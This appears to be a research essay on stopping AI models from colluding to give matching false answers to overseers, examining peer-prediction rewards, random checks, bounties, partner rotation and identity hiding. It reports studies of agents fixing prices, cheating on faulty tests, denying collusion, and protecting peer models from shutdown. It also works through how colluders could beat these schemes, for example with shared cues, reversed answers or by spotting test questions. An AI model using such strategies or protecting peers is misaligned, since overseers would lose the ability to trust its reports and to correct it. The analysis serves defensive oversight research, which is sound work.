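Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents selling the same product in a simulated market began to fix prices almost as soon as they had a private channel. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still matched prices to the penny by watching a public list. The list let each agent see what the others had done and respond in the next round, which two models answering a single question separately can't do.

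In one of Vaid's experiments, agents that worked alone, with no example to copy, cheated in 30 of 68 cases when the instructions added that any code passing the visible tests would be accepted. They cheated by producing the wrong value that the faulty test expected. If two such agents had worked separately on the same problem, both would have produced that value at least 19% of the time on average, and more often if some problems tempted agents more than others. This would not be collusion, because the agents had no reason to consider what anyone else would do, but an overseer comparing their outputs would see two models independently confirming a false result. A flawed grader can thus lead separate models that are trying to pass to the same wrong answer.

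The false denials suggest that models could also give matching false answers without agreeing on them first. The question was whether the model had accepted the offer, so the only possible lie was to deny it. Claude Sonnet 5 denied it in every trial where the observer had only its word, so two copies in an alliance would probably both have denied it if questioned separately. Zeng and Rudzicz didn't question both partners, so this prediction is untested, though it would be easy to test.

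Isolated models would also need a reason to prefer the same falsehood. In most of these cases the reason was a score. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* gives evidence of another motive. Every model tested, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, acted to protect another model without being given that goal. Their methods included deliberately introducing errors into their answers. If two models want to protect a third from shutdown or retraining, they share a reason to lie about whether it is safe, even if they have never exchanged a message.

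### What dissent is worth

Collusion often failed in these studies because one of the agents refused. In the game experiments, GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of a private channel, but only 30% of its acceptances led to an alliance, because it often chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner and Claude always declined. Collusion can also fail when no agent objects on principle. Anthropic's agents played a repeated game in which each could cooperate or betray the others. They could talk to each other, but they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same moment.

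A quarter of DeepMind's agents objected, while almost none of OpenAI's did. The difference may lie in the models or their training. OpenAI's message board also mostly attracted agents already inclined to cheat. Incentives differed too. Each false proof at DeepMind took a problem away from the honest agents, whereas a successful cheat at OpenAI would have helped many agents without hurting the others. This fits Drexler's argument that opposed aims make collusion harder to sustain. DeepMind's agents also had an obvious place to complain, while some of OpenAI's saw no way to reach a human.

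A lone dissenter can block a verdict that requires unanimity, but not one decided by majority. Among DeepMind's agents, objectors outnumbered cheats but were still a minority of all agents. An overseer who treated silence as approval would have missed most of the value of their objections.

Dissent also deters fewer agents once the system has accepted a cheat. Vaid had an honest agent post a warning in the team's chat that named the faulty test and the rule against cheating. After reading it, 20% of agents cheated when the record showed a cheat without a label, compared with 82% when the system had already accepted the cheat. In another experiment without labels, 61 of 80 agents followed a single cheat when there was no warning, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after a second. Overseers who let agents see each other's work should therefore read objections before they mark an answer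 as accepted.

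## Can rewards make honesty pay when models could collude?

Many of the agents in the last section cheated because it improved their score. An overseer who controls the score could try to reward honesty more than cheating. This is simple when the truth comes out later, as it does for weather forecasts. In an agreement check, though, the overseer can usually compare a model's answer only with the other models' answers. Economists have studied the same problem for more than twenty years, mostly with product reviewers, crowd workers and students who grade each other's essays.

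### Paying for agreement

The simplest scheme rewards two models whenever their answers match. Suppose an overseer asks yes/no questions, and the true answer is "yes" for half of them. Each model separately forms a private view of each question, which economists call its signal. Each signal is right 80% of the time, and the two models err independently. Two models that report their signals honestly match when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of questions. Two models that always answer "yes" match every time, so they get more reward even though their answers give the overseer no information.

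A strategy is a rule for turning a signal into an answer. Two strategies form an equilibrium if neither model could gain by changing only its own. Honesty is an equilibrium here, because a model with an honest partner matches 68% of the time by reporting its signal and 32% of the time by reporting the opposite. It is also an equilibrium for both models to always say "yes", because a model that said "no" would lose the match. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, call an equilibrium uninformative if the answers don't depend on the signals, as when both models always say "yes".

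Rewarding agreement also discourages anyone who knows something unusual from reporting it. The review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* describes a game that rewards two players for giving a picture the same label. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to write "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. A model that has found a subtle flaw in a proof would likewise do better to keep quiet if it expects the others to miss it.

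### Scoring predictions

Peer prediction pays participants for how well their answers predict other participants' answers. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, give the example of a product that is equally likely to be good or bad. Buyers have a good experience 85% of the time if the product is good and 45% of the time if it is bad. After one buyer has a bad experience, the next buyer still has a 54% chance of a good one. A buyer paid for matching the next buyer's report would therefore report a good experience even after a bad one.

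Under peer prediction, the system turns each report into a forecast of the next one. A report of "bad" becomes a forecast that the next buyer will say "good" with probability 0.54, and a report of "good" becomes a forecast of 0.71. The buyer's score is the logarithm of the forecast probability of the next buyer's report. After a bad experience, an honest report has an expected score of −0.69 and a false one has −0.75. Honesty is an equilibrium again, and buyers don't need to do any of the calculations.

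But if all buyers say "good" whatever happens, each scores −0.34, while honest buyers average −0.63. This is also an equilibrium, because a buyer who alone reported "bad" would score −0.62. In the example with two 80% accurate models, always saying "yes" still scores best under peer prediction. When "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be correct, each answer is treated as a forecast that the partner will say the same thing with probability 0.68, so the models score more when they match than when they don't.

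### Subtracting the agreement that comes for free

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, found a way to stop blind agreement from paying, using several questions at once. Two raters gain a point if they give the same answer to a question they share. They lose a point if one rater's answer to a second question matches the other's answer to a third. On average, each rater earns

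Pay = P(match on the same question) − P(match on different questions)

The table applies this rule to the example. The first column of figures also shows what plain agreement would pay.

| What both models do | Match on the same question | Match on different questions | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer honestly | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Always say "yes" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Reverse every honest answer | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
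| Follow an irrelevant cue that splits evenly | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The first two rows show that the rule removes the reward for blind agreement, since a model that always says "yes" earns nothing on average, whatever its partner does. Honesty is still an equilibrium, because a model with an honest partner would earn 0 by always saying "yes" and −0.18 by reversing its answers. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that no equilibrium gives a higher reward than honesty, even if raters differ in ability, as long as they can't tell the questions apart before working on them.

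The third row shows that the rule can't distinguish the truth from its opposite. Dasgupta and Ghosh consider reversing answers unnatural and risky, since it earns no more than honesty and loses money if the partner is honest. That is a fair judgement about raters who want only the pay, but two models that both prefer the falsehood have a reason to take the risk. If both reverse their answers, they earn as much as they would if both were honest.

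In the last row, the models ignore their signals and base their answers on an irrelevant feature of the question, such as whether it has an even number of words. This earns almost three times as much as honesty. Making the models more accurate doesn't solve the problem. Honest models that are right with probability *p* earn (2*p* − 1)²/2, which matches the 0.5 earned by using the irrelevant feature only if they are never wrong.

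Deceptive models might want to lie about only a few questions. Suppose they are honest on 95% of questions but both say "no" on the 5% that carry a cue they recognise. They then match on 69.6% of shared questions and 50.1% of different ones, and earn 0.195, compared with 0.18 for full honesty. If they instead reverse their honest answers on those 5%, they also earn 0.18. The guarantee doesn't cover either case, because the models can tell the questions apart. Dasgupta and Ghosh also assume that raters don't know who their partners are and so can't collude.

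### Making the truth pay best

*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* aims to make honesty pay strictly more than any other equilibrium, using only one yes/no question. The paper finds that ordinary peer prediction has seven to nine equilibria in this setting. Its method first chooses payments that make honesty the highest-paying of the equilibria in which answers depend on signals. It then fines each participant whenever all the *others* give the same answer. Participants can't affect their own fines, so the fines give them no reason to change their answers, but they make always saying "yes" expensive for the group.

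According to the paper, this is impossible with only two participants. It also requires uneven prior odds, because with even odds the truth and its opposite look the same, so the result doesn't cover the example above. The group must be large enough that honest participants are rarely unanimous. By the paper's calculation, 30 people are enough if the share who would honestly say "yes" could be anything from 50% to 90%. Accurate models agree much more often than those people would. If 29 honest models are each right 99% of the time and err independently, they are unanimous on about 75% of questions. The overseer would then be fining models for the same unanimity that an agreement check treats as evidence of truth.

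Shnayder and colleagues extended Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule to questions with more than two answers. The original rule can reward participants for merging similar answers. For example, two graders using a five-point scale can earn more if both report 1 whenever they think a paper deserves 1 or 2. The researchers used 325,523 peer assessments from online courses to test how often this problem could arise. The condition that rules it out held for about a third of the grading questions with three options and for none of those with more than three.

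Shnayder and colleagues' solution, called correlated agreement, counts two answers as matching if one makes the other more likely than usual. Grades of 1 and 2 already match under this rule, so graders gain nothing by merging them. The researchers prove that no pair of strategies pays more than honesty and that strategies which ignore the signal earn zero on average. This holds with as few as two participants and three questions. Some dishonest strategies can still earn as much as honesty, including reversing every answer to yes/no questions.

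Equal rewards for truth and lies aren't enough to keep a model honest if it wants to deceive. Shnayder and colleagues assume that participants care only about their pay, which excludes people such as a reviewer who praises a restaurant to bring it customers. A deceptive model resembles that reviewer. If two models each receive a reward of 0.18 whether they both tell the truth or both reverse it, even a small gain from the lie itself makes lying the better choice. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* treats the case where respondents care what the overseer decides as a separate problem that needs different mechanisms.

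Evidence from people is also discouraging. The review covers more than 25 mechanisms and advises against using them yet, because few studies have tested them and participants often don't understand how they work. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* cites an experiment on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, in which workers told the truth more often for a flat fee than under peer prediction. Language models may understand the payment rules better than those workers did, but that understanding would also help them find dishonest strategies that pay more.

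### Shared signals the overseer didn't intend

Evaluators can agree by relying on an irrelevant cue, like the one in the table. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) points out that students grading an essay can see its length, formatting and spelling at a glance. If they all base their grades on those features, they agree without judging the essay's quality.

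Gao and colleagues prove that no payment rule based only on participants' reports can guarantee that honesty pays best if the rule is designed without knowledge of how the signals are distributed. Such a rule can't adjust payments according to which signal the reports reflect. When students grade essays, for example, a rule might pay more for reports of one signal than of another. The better-paid signal could be the essay's quality in one class and its spelling in the next, and the rule would pay the same in both. If judging quality takes effort and checking spelling takes none, there are always situations in which every student prefers to grade on spelling.

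Shnayder and colleagues accept this point and show that such cues do no harm if the intended signal earns a higher reward than any other signal participants could share. In the example, the intended signal earns 0.18 and the cue earns 0.5, so the condition fails. Rewording the question for each model removes cues in the wording but not in the subject matter.

Dasgupta and Ghosh show that even a small chance of a trusted partner eliminates the equilibria in which everyone answers blindly. A blind rater earns nothing whether its partner is blind or honest, so any chance of meeting an honest partner makes honesty worthwhile. Collusion on a shared cue is harder to eliminate because it earns high rewards. If trusted partners are also 80% accurate, a model in the example would earn more by abandoning the cue only if more than about 74% of its partners were trusted.

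### Random checks against known answers

Gao and colleagues recommend dropping peer prediction if the overseer can obtain some reliable answers. With some probability, the overseer gets a trusted answer and pays the participant for agreeing with it; otherwise the participant gets a flat fee. Honesty then becomes a dominant strategy, one that pays best whatever the other participants do. The researchers had used such a system for peer grading in a large class over three years and found that it worked well.

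Gao and colleagues prove that the peer prediction mechanisms they examined don't reduce the number of checks needed. The example shows why. Suppose that the overseer pays one point for a correct answer on checked questions and uses Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule on the rest. A model whose partner follows the cue averages 0.5 points by following it too. If it answers honestly, it averages 0.8 points on checked questions and zero on the others, so the overseer has to check more than 62.5% of answers before honesty earns more. If the overseer instead pays a flat fee for unchecked answers, following the cue earns nothing extra on them. Any amount of checking then makes honesty the better choice, provided that honest answers take no extra effort. If the effort is equivalent to losing 0.03 points per answer, the overseer has to check more than 10% of answers.

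These calculations still leave out any gain from the lie itself. Suppose that a model gains *G* from a lie the overseer believes and loses *L* from a lie that a check exposes. If the overseer checks a random fraction *r* of answers and every check finds the truth, a lie is worth (1 − *r*)*G* − *rL* on average. It stops paying when

r = G / (G + L)

With *G* = 1 and *L* = 20, this is 1/21, or 4.8%, so the overseer needs 48 checks per thousand answers. If a check exposes only half the lies, the overseer needs to check twice as many answers. The partner's behaviour doesn't appear in the formula, so agreeing with other liars gives a model no protection from a check.

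Dasgupta and Ghosh considered random checks too wasteful for large numbers of questions. Whether they are too wasteful depends on the size of the penalty, *L*, relative to the gain from lying, *G*. If *L* only equals *G*, the overseer has to check half the answers. If a lie would gain the model 1,000 and the penalty is 20, the overseer has to check 98% of them. The most serious lies may therefore be the hardest to deter with random checks.

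A model that checks another model's answers needs an incentive to do so. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies a "solver" that answers questions and an "auditor" that chooses whether to check it. Suppose the auditor gains 10 points for each lie it catches, loses 1 for each audit and loses nothing for a false alarm. Auditing is then worthwhile only when more than 10% of answers are lies. In equilibrium, exactly 10% of answers are lies, and the auditor checks just often enough to make the solver indifferent between lying and being honest. If the overseer doubles the gap between the solver's reward and its penalty, the auditor checks half as often and the share of lies stays at 10%.

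Agarwal and colleagues found that models don't settle reliably at this equilibrium, so they adjusted the rewards during training. In a test with Qwen2.5-7B, where one agent wrote programs and another checked them, this cut false solutions by 52% compared with the best alternatives they tried. An overseer who wants checks to deter lying could also decide in advance how often to check, instead of letting the auditor judge whether each check is worthwhile.

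### Questions nobody can check

Threatening to check an answer doesn't deter a model from lying if it knows that no check is possible. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* lists several questions that can't be checked, including what a person privately experienced, what would have happened under a policy nobody adopted, and what will happen in the distant future. The review notes that even an unlikely check can keep honesty worthwhile. For example, an overseer who asks whether ten studies would replicate needs only some chance of repeating one of them, as long as respondents can't tell which.

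In other cases the truth comes out too late for the reward to matter. The review describes an adviser who estimates a firm's risk of bankruptcy and will be paid only if the firm survives. The adviser does best by reporting zero risk, because an accurate warning would earn nothing if the firm failed. A model that vouches for a dangerous successor may be in a similar position, since a successful lie could leave the overseer unable to penalise it.

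Models may also recognise which questions are tests. Dasgupta and Ghosh credit a Udacity executive with raising this concern about students, who might grade the screening assignments carefully and later ones carelessly. Suppose 10% of the questions are tests, and a model recognises 90% of them without mistaking any real question for a test. Only 1.1% of the remaining questions are then tests, well below the 4.8% needed in the example, so the model can expect a higher reward from lying on them than from answering honestly.

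An overseer can avoid this by choosing which real answers to check after the models have given them. The models then can't know which answers the overseer will check, although they may still know which ones it could verify. Some checks might take experts weeks, but the overseer has to be willing to do those too. If the overseer only checks answers that are quick to verify, models can safely lie about the rest.

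### Paying a model to expose its partner

A colluding model can identify the lie, so an overseer could offer it a reward for revealing it. Suppose two models have told the same lie. Each gains 1 if the lie survives and loses 20 if its partner exposes it, and the overseer offers a bounty *B* for exposing it. If a model is certain that its partner will stay silent, *B* must exceed 1 to make confessing the better choice. If it assigns probability *e* to its partner confessing, the expected value of staying silent is (1 − *e*) − 20*e*, which falls to zero when *e* is about 4.8%, so any bounty is then enough.

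With a bounty above 20, the pair could gain overall by staging a lie and having one model expose it. Below that level, the pair loses more from exposing a lie than it gains from the bounty. That joint loss doesn't matter to a model that cares only about its own outcome, but two models that care about their combined outcome would stay silent. Copies might also stay silent for the reasons discussed earlier.

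Exposure can also make a hard question checkable. An overseer who can't find a back door in a large program may be able to confirm one if a model points to the right line. Random checks can't easily do this, because the overseer still has to search without help. The advantage disappears if the model has no evidence the overseer can check, as with a forecast or a judgement that a plan is safe.

A bounty might also encourage false accusations. If a model earns 5 for a confirmed accusation and loses 20 for a rejected one, it gains on average from accusing an honest partner only if the overseer will confirm the accusation more than 80% of the time. But if the overseer can't tell true accusations from false ones, a model that reports a real lie faces nearly the same odds, so the penalty will deter it too. Bounties therefore work best where true accusations come with evidence that is hard to fake.

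No published experiment appears to have offered language models a reward for exposing a partner in collusion. The closest evidence comes from Agarwal and colleagues, who rewarded an auditor during training for catching another agent's mistakes, though the auditor had no lie of its own to hide. Some models already report cheating without being offered a reward, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in Vaid's experiments.

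### If the model doesn't want the reward

One way for an overseer to offer rewards is to promise something in the prompt, such as points, money or continued use of the model. The promise can influence the model only if the model wants the reward and expects the overseer to deliver it. A model that doesn't care about the penalty has an *L* of zero, so the formula gives a required check rate of 100%. The overseer also can't observe *G* or *L* directly, and a deceptive model could misreport both.

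The other way is to reward the model during training, which changes its weights. Agarwal and colleagues use "incentive" to mean a training signal that makes a behaviour more likely, without assuming that the model thinks about rewards. A model can therefore learn to expose lies even if it doesn't value the reward. But training strengthens whatever behaviour is rewarded, including answering from a shared cue if that earns more reward than honesty. A model trained on questions with known answers might also stay honest on those and lie on the rest. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids retraining the models. It uses peer prediction to adjust how they choose their answers, and keeps those choices close to a truthful starting point, which an overseer of untrusted models may not have.

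Instructions may sometimes influence current models more than payoffs do. In a simulated market in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two AI sellers with a long-term outlook raised prices by 57%. When the prompt told sellers to avoid collusion, without saying how, prices fell almost to cost, even though higher prices would still have earned them more. A model that intends to deceive its overseer may ignore such an instruction.

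Random checks are useful even if they don't deter lying. Suppose two models tell fifty lies in a thousand answers, all on questions the overseer can check. Checking 4.8% of the answers at random will expose at least one lie about 91% of the time. The overseer can then stop relying on either model.

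## Does changing which models are paired help?

Overseers can also make collusion harder by changing which models answer together. They can replace copies of one model with models from other developers, draw the models for each question at random, or keep each model from knowing which model it is paired with. Each change interferes with a different part of a joint lie, though overseers may well make all three at once.

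Models from different developers are more likely to choose different falsehoods, since models from one family give matching answers more often and make more similar honest errors. Mixing developers may also bring in a model that refuses to lie. Choosing the models at random doesn't affect which falsehood each would choose, but it makes each colluder less sure that its partner will join in. Hiding the models' identities stops a model from recognising a copy or an ally and using that to judge when a lie is safe.

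Nobody seems to have tested any of these changes on models that were trying to agree on a false answer. The closest evidence comes from simulated markets, coordination games and an experiment with pollution auditors in India.

### Models from different developers

Sellers collude on price when they all keep prices above the competitive level. In *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), Lee put four AI sellers in a simulated market for 200 rounds. They couldn't communicate, but each saw everyone's prices from the last 20 rounds. Lee used the cheapest model from each of four developers, with reasoning set as low as possible, and ran each combination 20 times. The table shows how much of the possible gain from collusion the sellers captured, where 0 is competitive profit and 1 is monopoly profit.

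| Models in the mixed market | Gain captured | Average when each model had a market to itself |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 |
| All four | 0.02 | 0.40 |

(A negative figure means that sellers earned less than competitive ones would, because prices were either too low or so high that buyers left.)

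Mixing developers did not reliably reduce collusion. Sellers in mixed markets captured an average of 0.31 of the gain, compared with 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be chance. Gemini and Claude colluded more together than apart. Collusion fell most in the market with all four developers, but that drop is not statistically significant after correcting for the seven mixtures tested. Any reduction may also be due to GPT, whose prices tended to keep drifting, rather than to variety. Markets that included GPT settled on stable prices in at most 5 of 20 runs, while all the others did so in at least 14.

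*Institutional AI* (2026) reports a similar result in a different market game, where two sellers could collude by each taking over the market for one of two products. On a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 is severe collusion, pairs running on the same model averaged between 2.80 and 3.20, and pairs of models from different developers averaged between 2.93 and 3.60.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, giving sellers different aims or information lowered prices more than pairing models of different sizes. Two copies of a model, both told to value long-term profit, raised prices 22% above the competitive level. Replacing one with a smaller model made almost no difference (21%). The increase fell to 10% when one seller was told to value only immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less access to its competitor's past prices. This suggests that an overseer should pair models with different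 aims and information, and not rely on a difference in size. However, the researchers set the sellers' aims in the prompt, and an overseer can't easily find out a deceptive model's aims.

Markets probably understate how much mixing models would help an agreement check, because sellers can adjust to each other over many rounds. Only the opening round of Lee's experiment resembles putting one question to separate models. In that round, Gemini sellers set a price of 3.00 in all 220 cases, and Claude sellers set 2.50 in all 220 of theirs. Copies of the same model therefore always matched, but Gemini never matched Claude. When Gemini and Claude shared a market, they still settled on stable prices in all 20 runs, but models that never see each other's answers can't close a gap this way.

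### Drawing partners from a pool

Suppose an overseer has six models, four of which would collude, and draws a new panel at random for each question. Six of the fifteen possible pairs consist of two colluders, so a random pair is all colluders 40% of the time. The chance falls to 20% for a panel of three and about 7% for a panel of four, and a panel of five always includes at least one honest model.

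| Panel size | All members collude | Most members collude | A colluder's chance that all its partners collude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| Three | 20% | 80% | 30% |
| Four | 7% | 60% | 10% |

These odds protect an overseer who requires every model to agree. An overseer who accepts a majority verdict from three models is worse off than with a pair, because colluders are the majority in 80% of draws.

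If all six models would collude, pairing them at random doesn't help. This could easily happen if all six are copies of one model. The overseer also won't usually know how many models would collude. If three would, a random pair contains two colluders 20% of the time, and if five would, 67% of the time.

Drawing a new random pair for each question spreads the risk but doesn't reduce the average number of agreed lies, because a fixed pair chosen blindly has the same 40% chance of being two colluders. In the earlier example, colluders lie on fifty questions out of a thousand. If honest models know the answers to those fifty, a fixed pair has a 40% chance of passing all fifty lies. With a new pair for each question, about twenty lies pass, and on about 27 questions a colluder contradicts an honest model. An agreed answer is then right about 95% of the time, compared with 91% for a fixed pair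 of colluders.

The 27 contradictions are easy to miss among the roughly 260 questions on which honest errors make the models disagree. Agreement on any of the fifty questions is also still misleading, because six of every seven pairs that agree on one of them agree on the lie. The pool has only two honest models, so a panel of three or four can be unanimous on one of these questions only if it is wrong.

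Random draws may also deter colluders from lying at all, though much less if the models can find out who else is on the panel. A colluder that doesn't know its partner has a 60% chance of being paired with another colluder. If colluders choose the same falsehood only 80% of the time, the chance that the lie succeeds falls to 48%. That is below the 50% a model needed in the earlier example when gain and loss were equal, so it would now do better to tell the truth. But a colluder that can identify its partner can choose to lie only when paired with another colluder. That still happens in 40% of pairs, and no honest model is there to contradict the lie.

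Changing partners also prevents two models from building up trust over repeated rounds. In a game where each player could cooperate or betray the other, people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% of the time when partners changed. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compared these figures with the behaviour of five small models. Qwen cooperated in every round under both conditions, Gemma's rate fell only from 93% to 88%, and Phi's rose from 28% to 50%. This is weak evidence about models in general, because it comes from a high-school project that used mostly 7- and 8-billion-parameter models and simulated the changing partner with a model that had no memory. Still, an overseer can't assume that models will trust strangers less because people do.

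### How rotation can spread a convention

Rotating partners can backfire if the models remember earlier rounds. Two models that always work together may develop a convention that no other model knows. If they change partners, they can spread that convention through the whole pool.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli tested how this happens in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (*Science Advances*, 2025). They created groups of 24 copies of one model and repeatedly drew two at random. Each named a letter from a list of ten, which each saw in a different order. They gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents remembered their last five rounds, including their partners' choices, but didn't know who their partners were or that they belonged to a group.

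At first, few pairs matched. By round 15, whole groups had settled on a single letter with every model tested except the oldest, Llama 2. Groups of up to 200 agents also agreed, although the scoring rewarded only matches within pairs. In a version with two letters, Llama 3.1 agents that matched in the first round kept their letter 99.4% of the time, and those that did not match switched 97.3% of the time.

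Testing the agents one at a time would not have shown which letter the group would choose. Llama 3.1 agents with no memory chose Q 49% of the time and M 51%, which is consistent with no preference, yet their groups settled on M more often. So an overseer who asks each model separately which falsehood it would choose may not learn which one the pool will adopt after many rounds together.

Ashery and colleagues then took groups that had settled on one letter and planted agents in them that always gave a different one. The share of planted agents needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. The 2% case used groups of 48, so one planted agent was enough. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports a narrower range for newer experiments on twelve models. Two models needed a minority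 of 20%, five needed 30% or more, and in two others no minority of any size tested could overturn the convention.

Some critics argued that the models might only be repeating what they had read about such games. In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery and colleagues cited the tipping points and the biases that appeared only in groups as evidence against this. The dispute matters little to an overseer, because models that learned this behaviour from their training data would still converge.

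If the overseer rewards agreement, one model that always repeats the same falsehood might draw others into it. A minority of honest models that always tell the truth might also break up a false convention. In the pool of six, the two honest models make up a third of the group, which would have been enough to change the convention in some of these experiments but not in others. The comparison is loose because the agents in the experiments had no reason to prefer one letter to another, and colluders that want the overseer to believe a particular falsehood would be harder to sway.

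### Clearing memory between rounds

An overseer can stop conventions from building up by having models answer each question with no memory of earlier ones. In experiments by Ashery and colleagues, agents with empty memories chose almost evenly between Q and M, so two of them would have matched only about half the time. But when agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they overwhelmingly chose "A" even in the first round. Clearing memory removes what models learned from each other but not the focal points they already shared.

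Using models from different developers can weaken those remaining focal points, as Lee's opening prices suggest. This works best when the models also have no memory of earlier rounds, because a mixed panel with memory can gradually overcome its differences, while copies of one model may not need to learn anything to coordinate.

To clear the models' memory, the overseer has to start a new conversation and, as with hidden codes, also close off shared files and withhold the results of earlier rounds. Training the models on those results can put a convention into their weights, where a new conversation won't remove it.

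### Hiding who the partner is

Models may behave differently when they think their partner is similar to them. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) found that telling models how similar their partner was could lead them to cooperate, though the effect varied widely between models. In *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), telling models that they were playing against themselves increased cooperation in some cases and reduced it in others. GPT-5.2 also coordinated worse in one game when told its partner was a copy. Hiding identities therefore removes information that would help some models collude but would make others coordinate worse.

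Pairing models from different developers may also help. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) gave groups of 9 to 25 agents simple joint tasks, such as electing a leader. The agents came from up to five model families. When agents could see each other's family names, they split into factions along those lines, even if the researchers had shuffled the names or replaced them with colours. Groups with visible names succeeded 81% of the time, and groups without them 96%.

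These agents had honest tasks, but colluders might divide in the same way. If so, whether an overseer should show the models each other's names depends on the panel. Names could help copies of one model find each other, so an overseer should hide them when copies might end up together. On a panel with only one model from each developer, names can't reveal a copy and might make the models less willing to cooperate. An overseer could also show false names, since the agents formed factions around those too, but this would work only until the models suspected it.

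Removing names may not be enough if one model reads another's text. In *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), G. and Lindsey found that models predict what comes next with more confidence after reading their own text than after reading another model's. The effect was almost absent in the smallest models and strongest in the largest. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), G. asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model whether it had written various one-sentence summaries. It said it had written its own about 85% to 88% of the time, and almost never said so of summaries written by people. However, it was similarly confident about summaries by an earlier version of itself, from before its final training, so it may mistake a closely related model for a copy of itself.

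Researchers disagree about how generally models can recognise their own text. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that some studies found that models do so more often than chance, while a test of ten models found that they rarely do. Separate classifiers can identify very accurately which model wrote a text, so the text contains clues to its source even if many models don't use them when asked. A model may also favour its own text without identifying it as its own. In *More Than Mimicking Reviewers* (2026), a model called Sol selected from a mixed pool of review comments with the developers' names removed, and 319 of its 320 choices were comments by Sol. It may only have preferred the style, but a reviewer with that preference would approve a copy's false answer just as readily.

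Hiding the partner's identity works best when the models answer separately and don't read each other's work. Even then, if developers usually build panels from copies of one model, a model might guess that its partner is a copy, and would often be right. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* also found that models asked to compare themselves with another model by reading its reasoning tended to judge the two highly similar. The overseer therefore has to vary which models are on the panel, so that a model that assumes its partner is a copy will often be wrong.

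### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence for assigning checkers at random comes from a study of human auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions for the regulator. Because factories chose and paid their auditors, an auditor with a reputation for leniency could win more business. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 factories, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Under the usual system, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit.

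For about half the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated 20% of the readings without warning. In the second year, the researchers also paid more to auditors whose readings matched the engineers' more closely. Auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so differences in honesty between auditors do not fully explain the improvement.

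The experiment can't show how much random assignment contributed, because every factory in the treatment group got the whole package. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. A factory could bribe whichever auditor it was assigned if no one repeated the readings. Without random assignment, auditors would still gain business from a reputation for leniency, which would weaken the effect of the repeat readings. The fee also had to be high enough to cover the measurements. Factories had been paying about 24,000 rupees per audit, less than the measurements usually cost, so some auditors had probably not taken them all. The researchers have some evidence that paying for accuracy helped separately, but it doesn't come from a randomized comparison.

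The comparison with AI models is imperfect. Random assignment in Gujarat removed much of the auditors' reason to lie, which was the hope of more work from the same factory. A deceptive model doesn't depend on its partner for work, so it may want the overseer to believe a falsehood whoever its partner is. The auditors also came from dozens of separate firms, while a pool of copies may behave like one firm under several names. Most importantly, the engineers could measure the pollution again, while an overseer can do the same only for answers that somebody can check.

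An experiment with models could separate the effects that Duflo and colleagues had to test together. Researchers could instruct four of six models to give the same false answer whenever they expected not to be caught, then put the same thousand questions to the pool while changing one condition at a time: the mix of developers, how partners are drawn, whether models know their partners, or whether they remember earlier rounds. They could then measure how much each change reduces the number of agreed false answers.

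## What does a weaker trusted model contribute?

If every capable model in a pool would collude, pairing them differently doesn't help. The overseer could instead add a weaker trusted model, but it would get many hard questions wrong.

### A vote that is right 60% of the time

Suppose two strong untrusted models agree on 1,000 answers, of which 990 are true and 10 are agreed lies. A trusted model answers the same questions and is right 60% of the time. It disagrees with 40% of the true answers, or 396. It also disagrees with the six lies where its own answer is right, and with any of the other four where it makes a different mistake. So at most 10 of its 406 disagreements, or 2.5%, are with lies. On yes/no questions, which have only one wrong answer, the figure is 1.5% (6 of 402).

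The objections do carry some information. An overseer who investigated all 402 objections to yes/no answers would find six lies, compared with about four among 402 answers picked at random, since 1% of all the answers are lies. But this is a lot of work to find two extra lies, and the table shows how accurate the trusted model has to be before its objections are very useful.

| Trusted model's accuracy | True answers it disputes | Lies it disputes | Objections that point to a lie |
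|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 396 | 6 to 10 | 1.5% to 2.5% |
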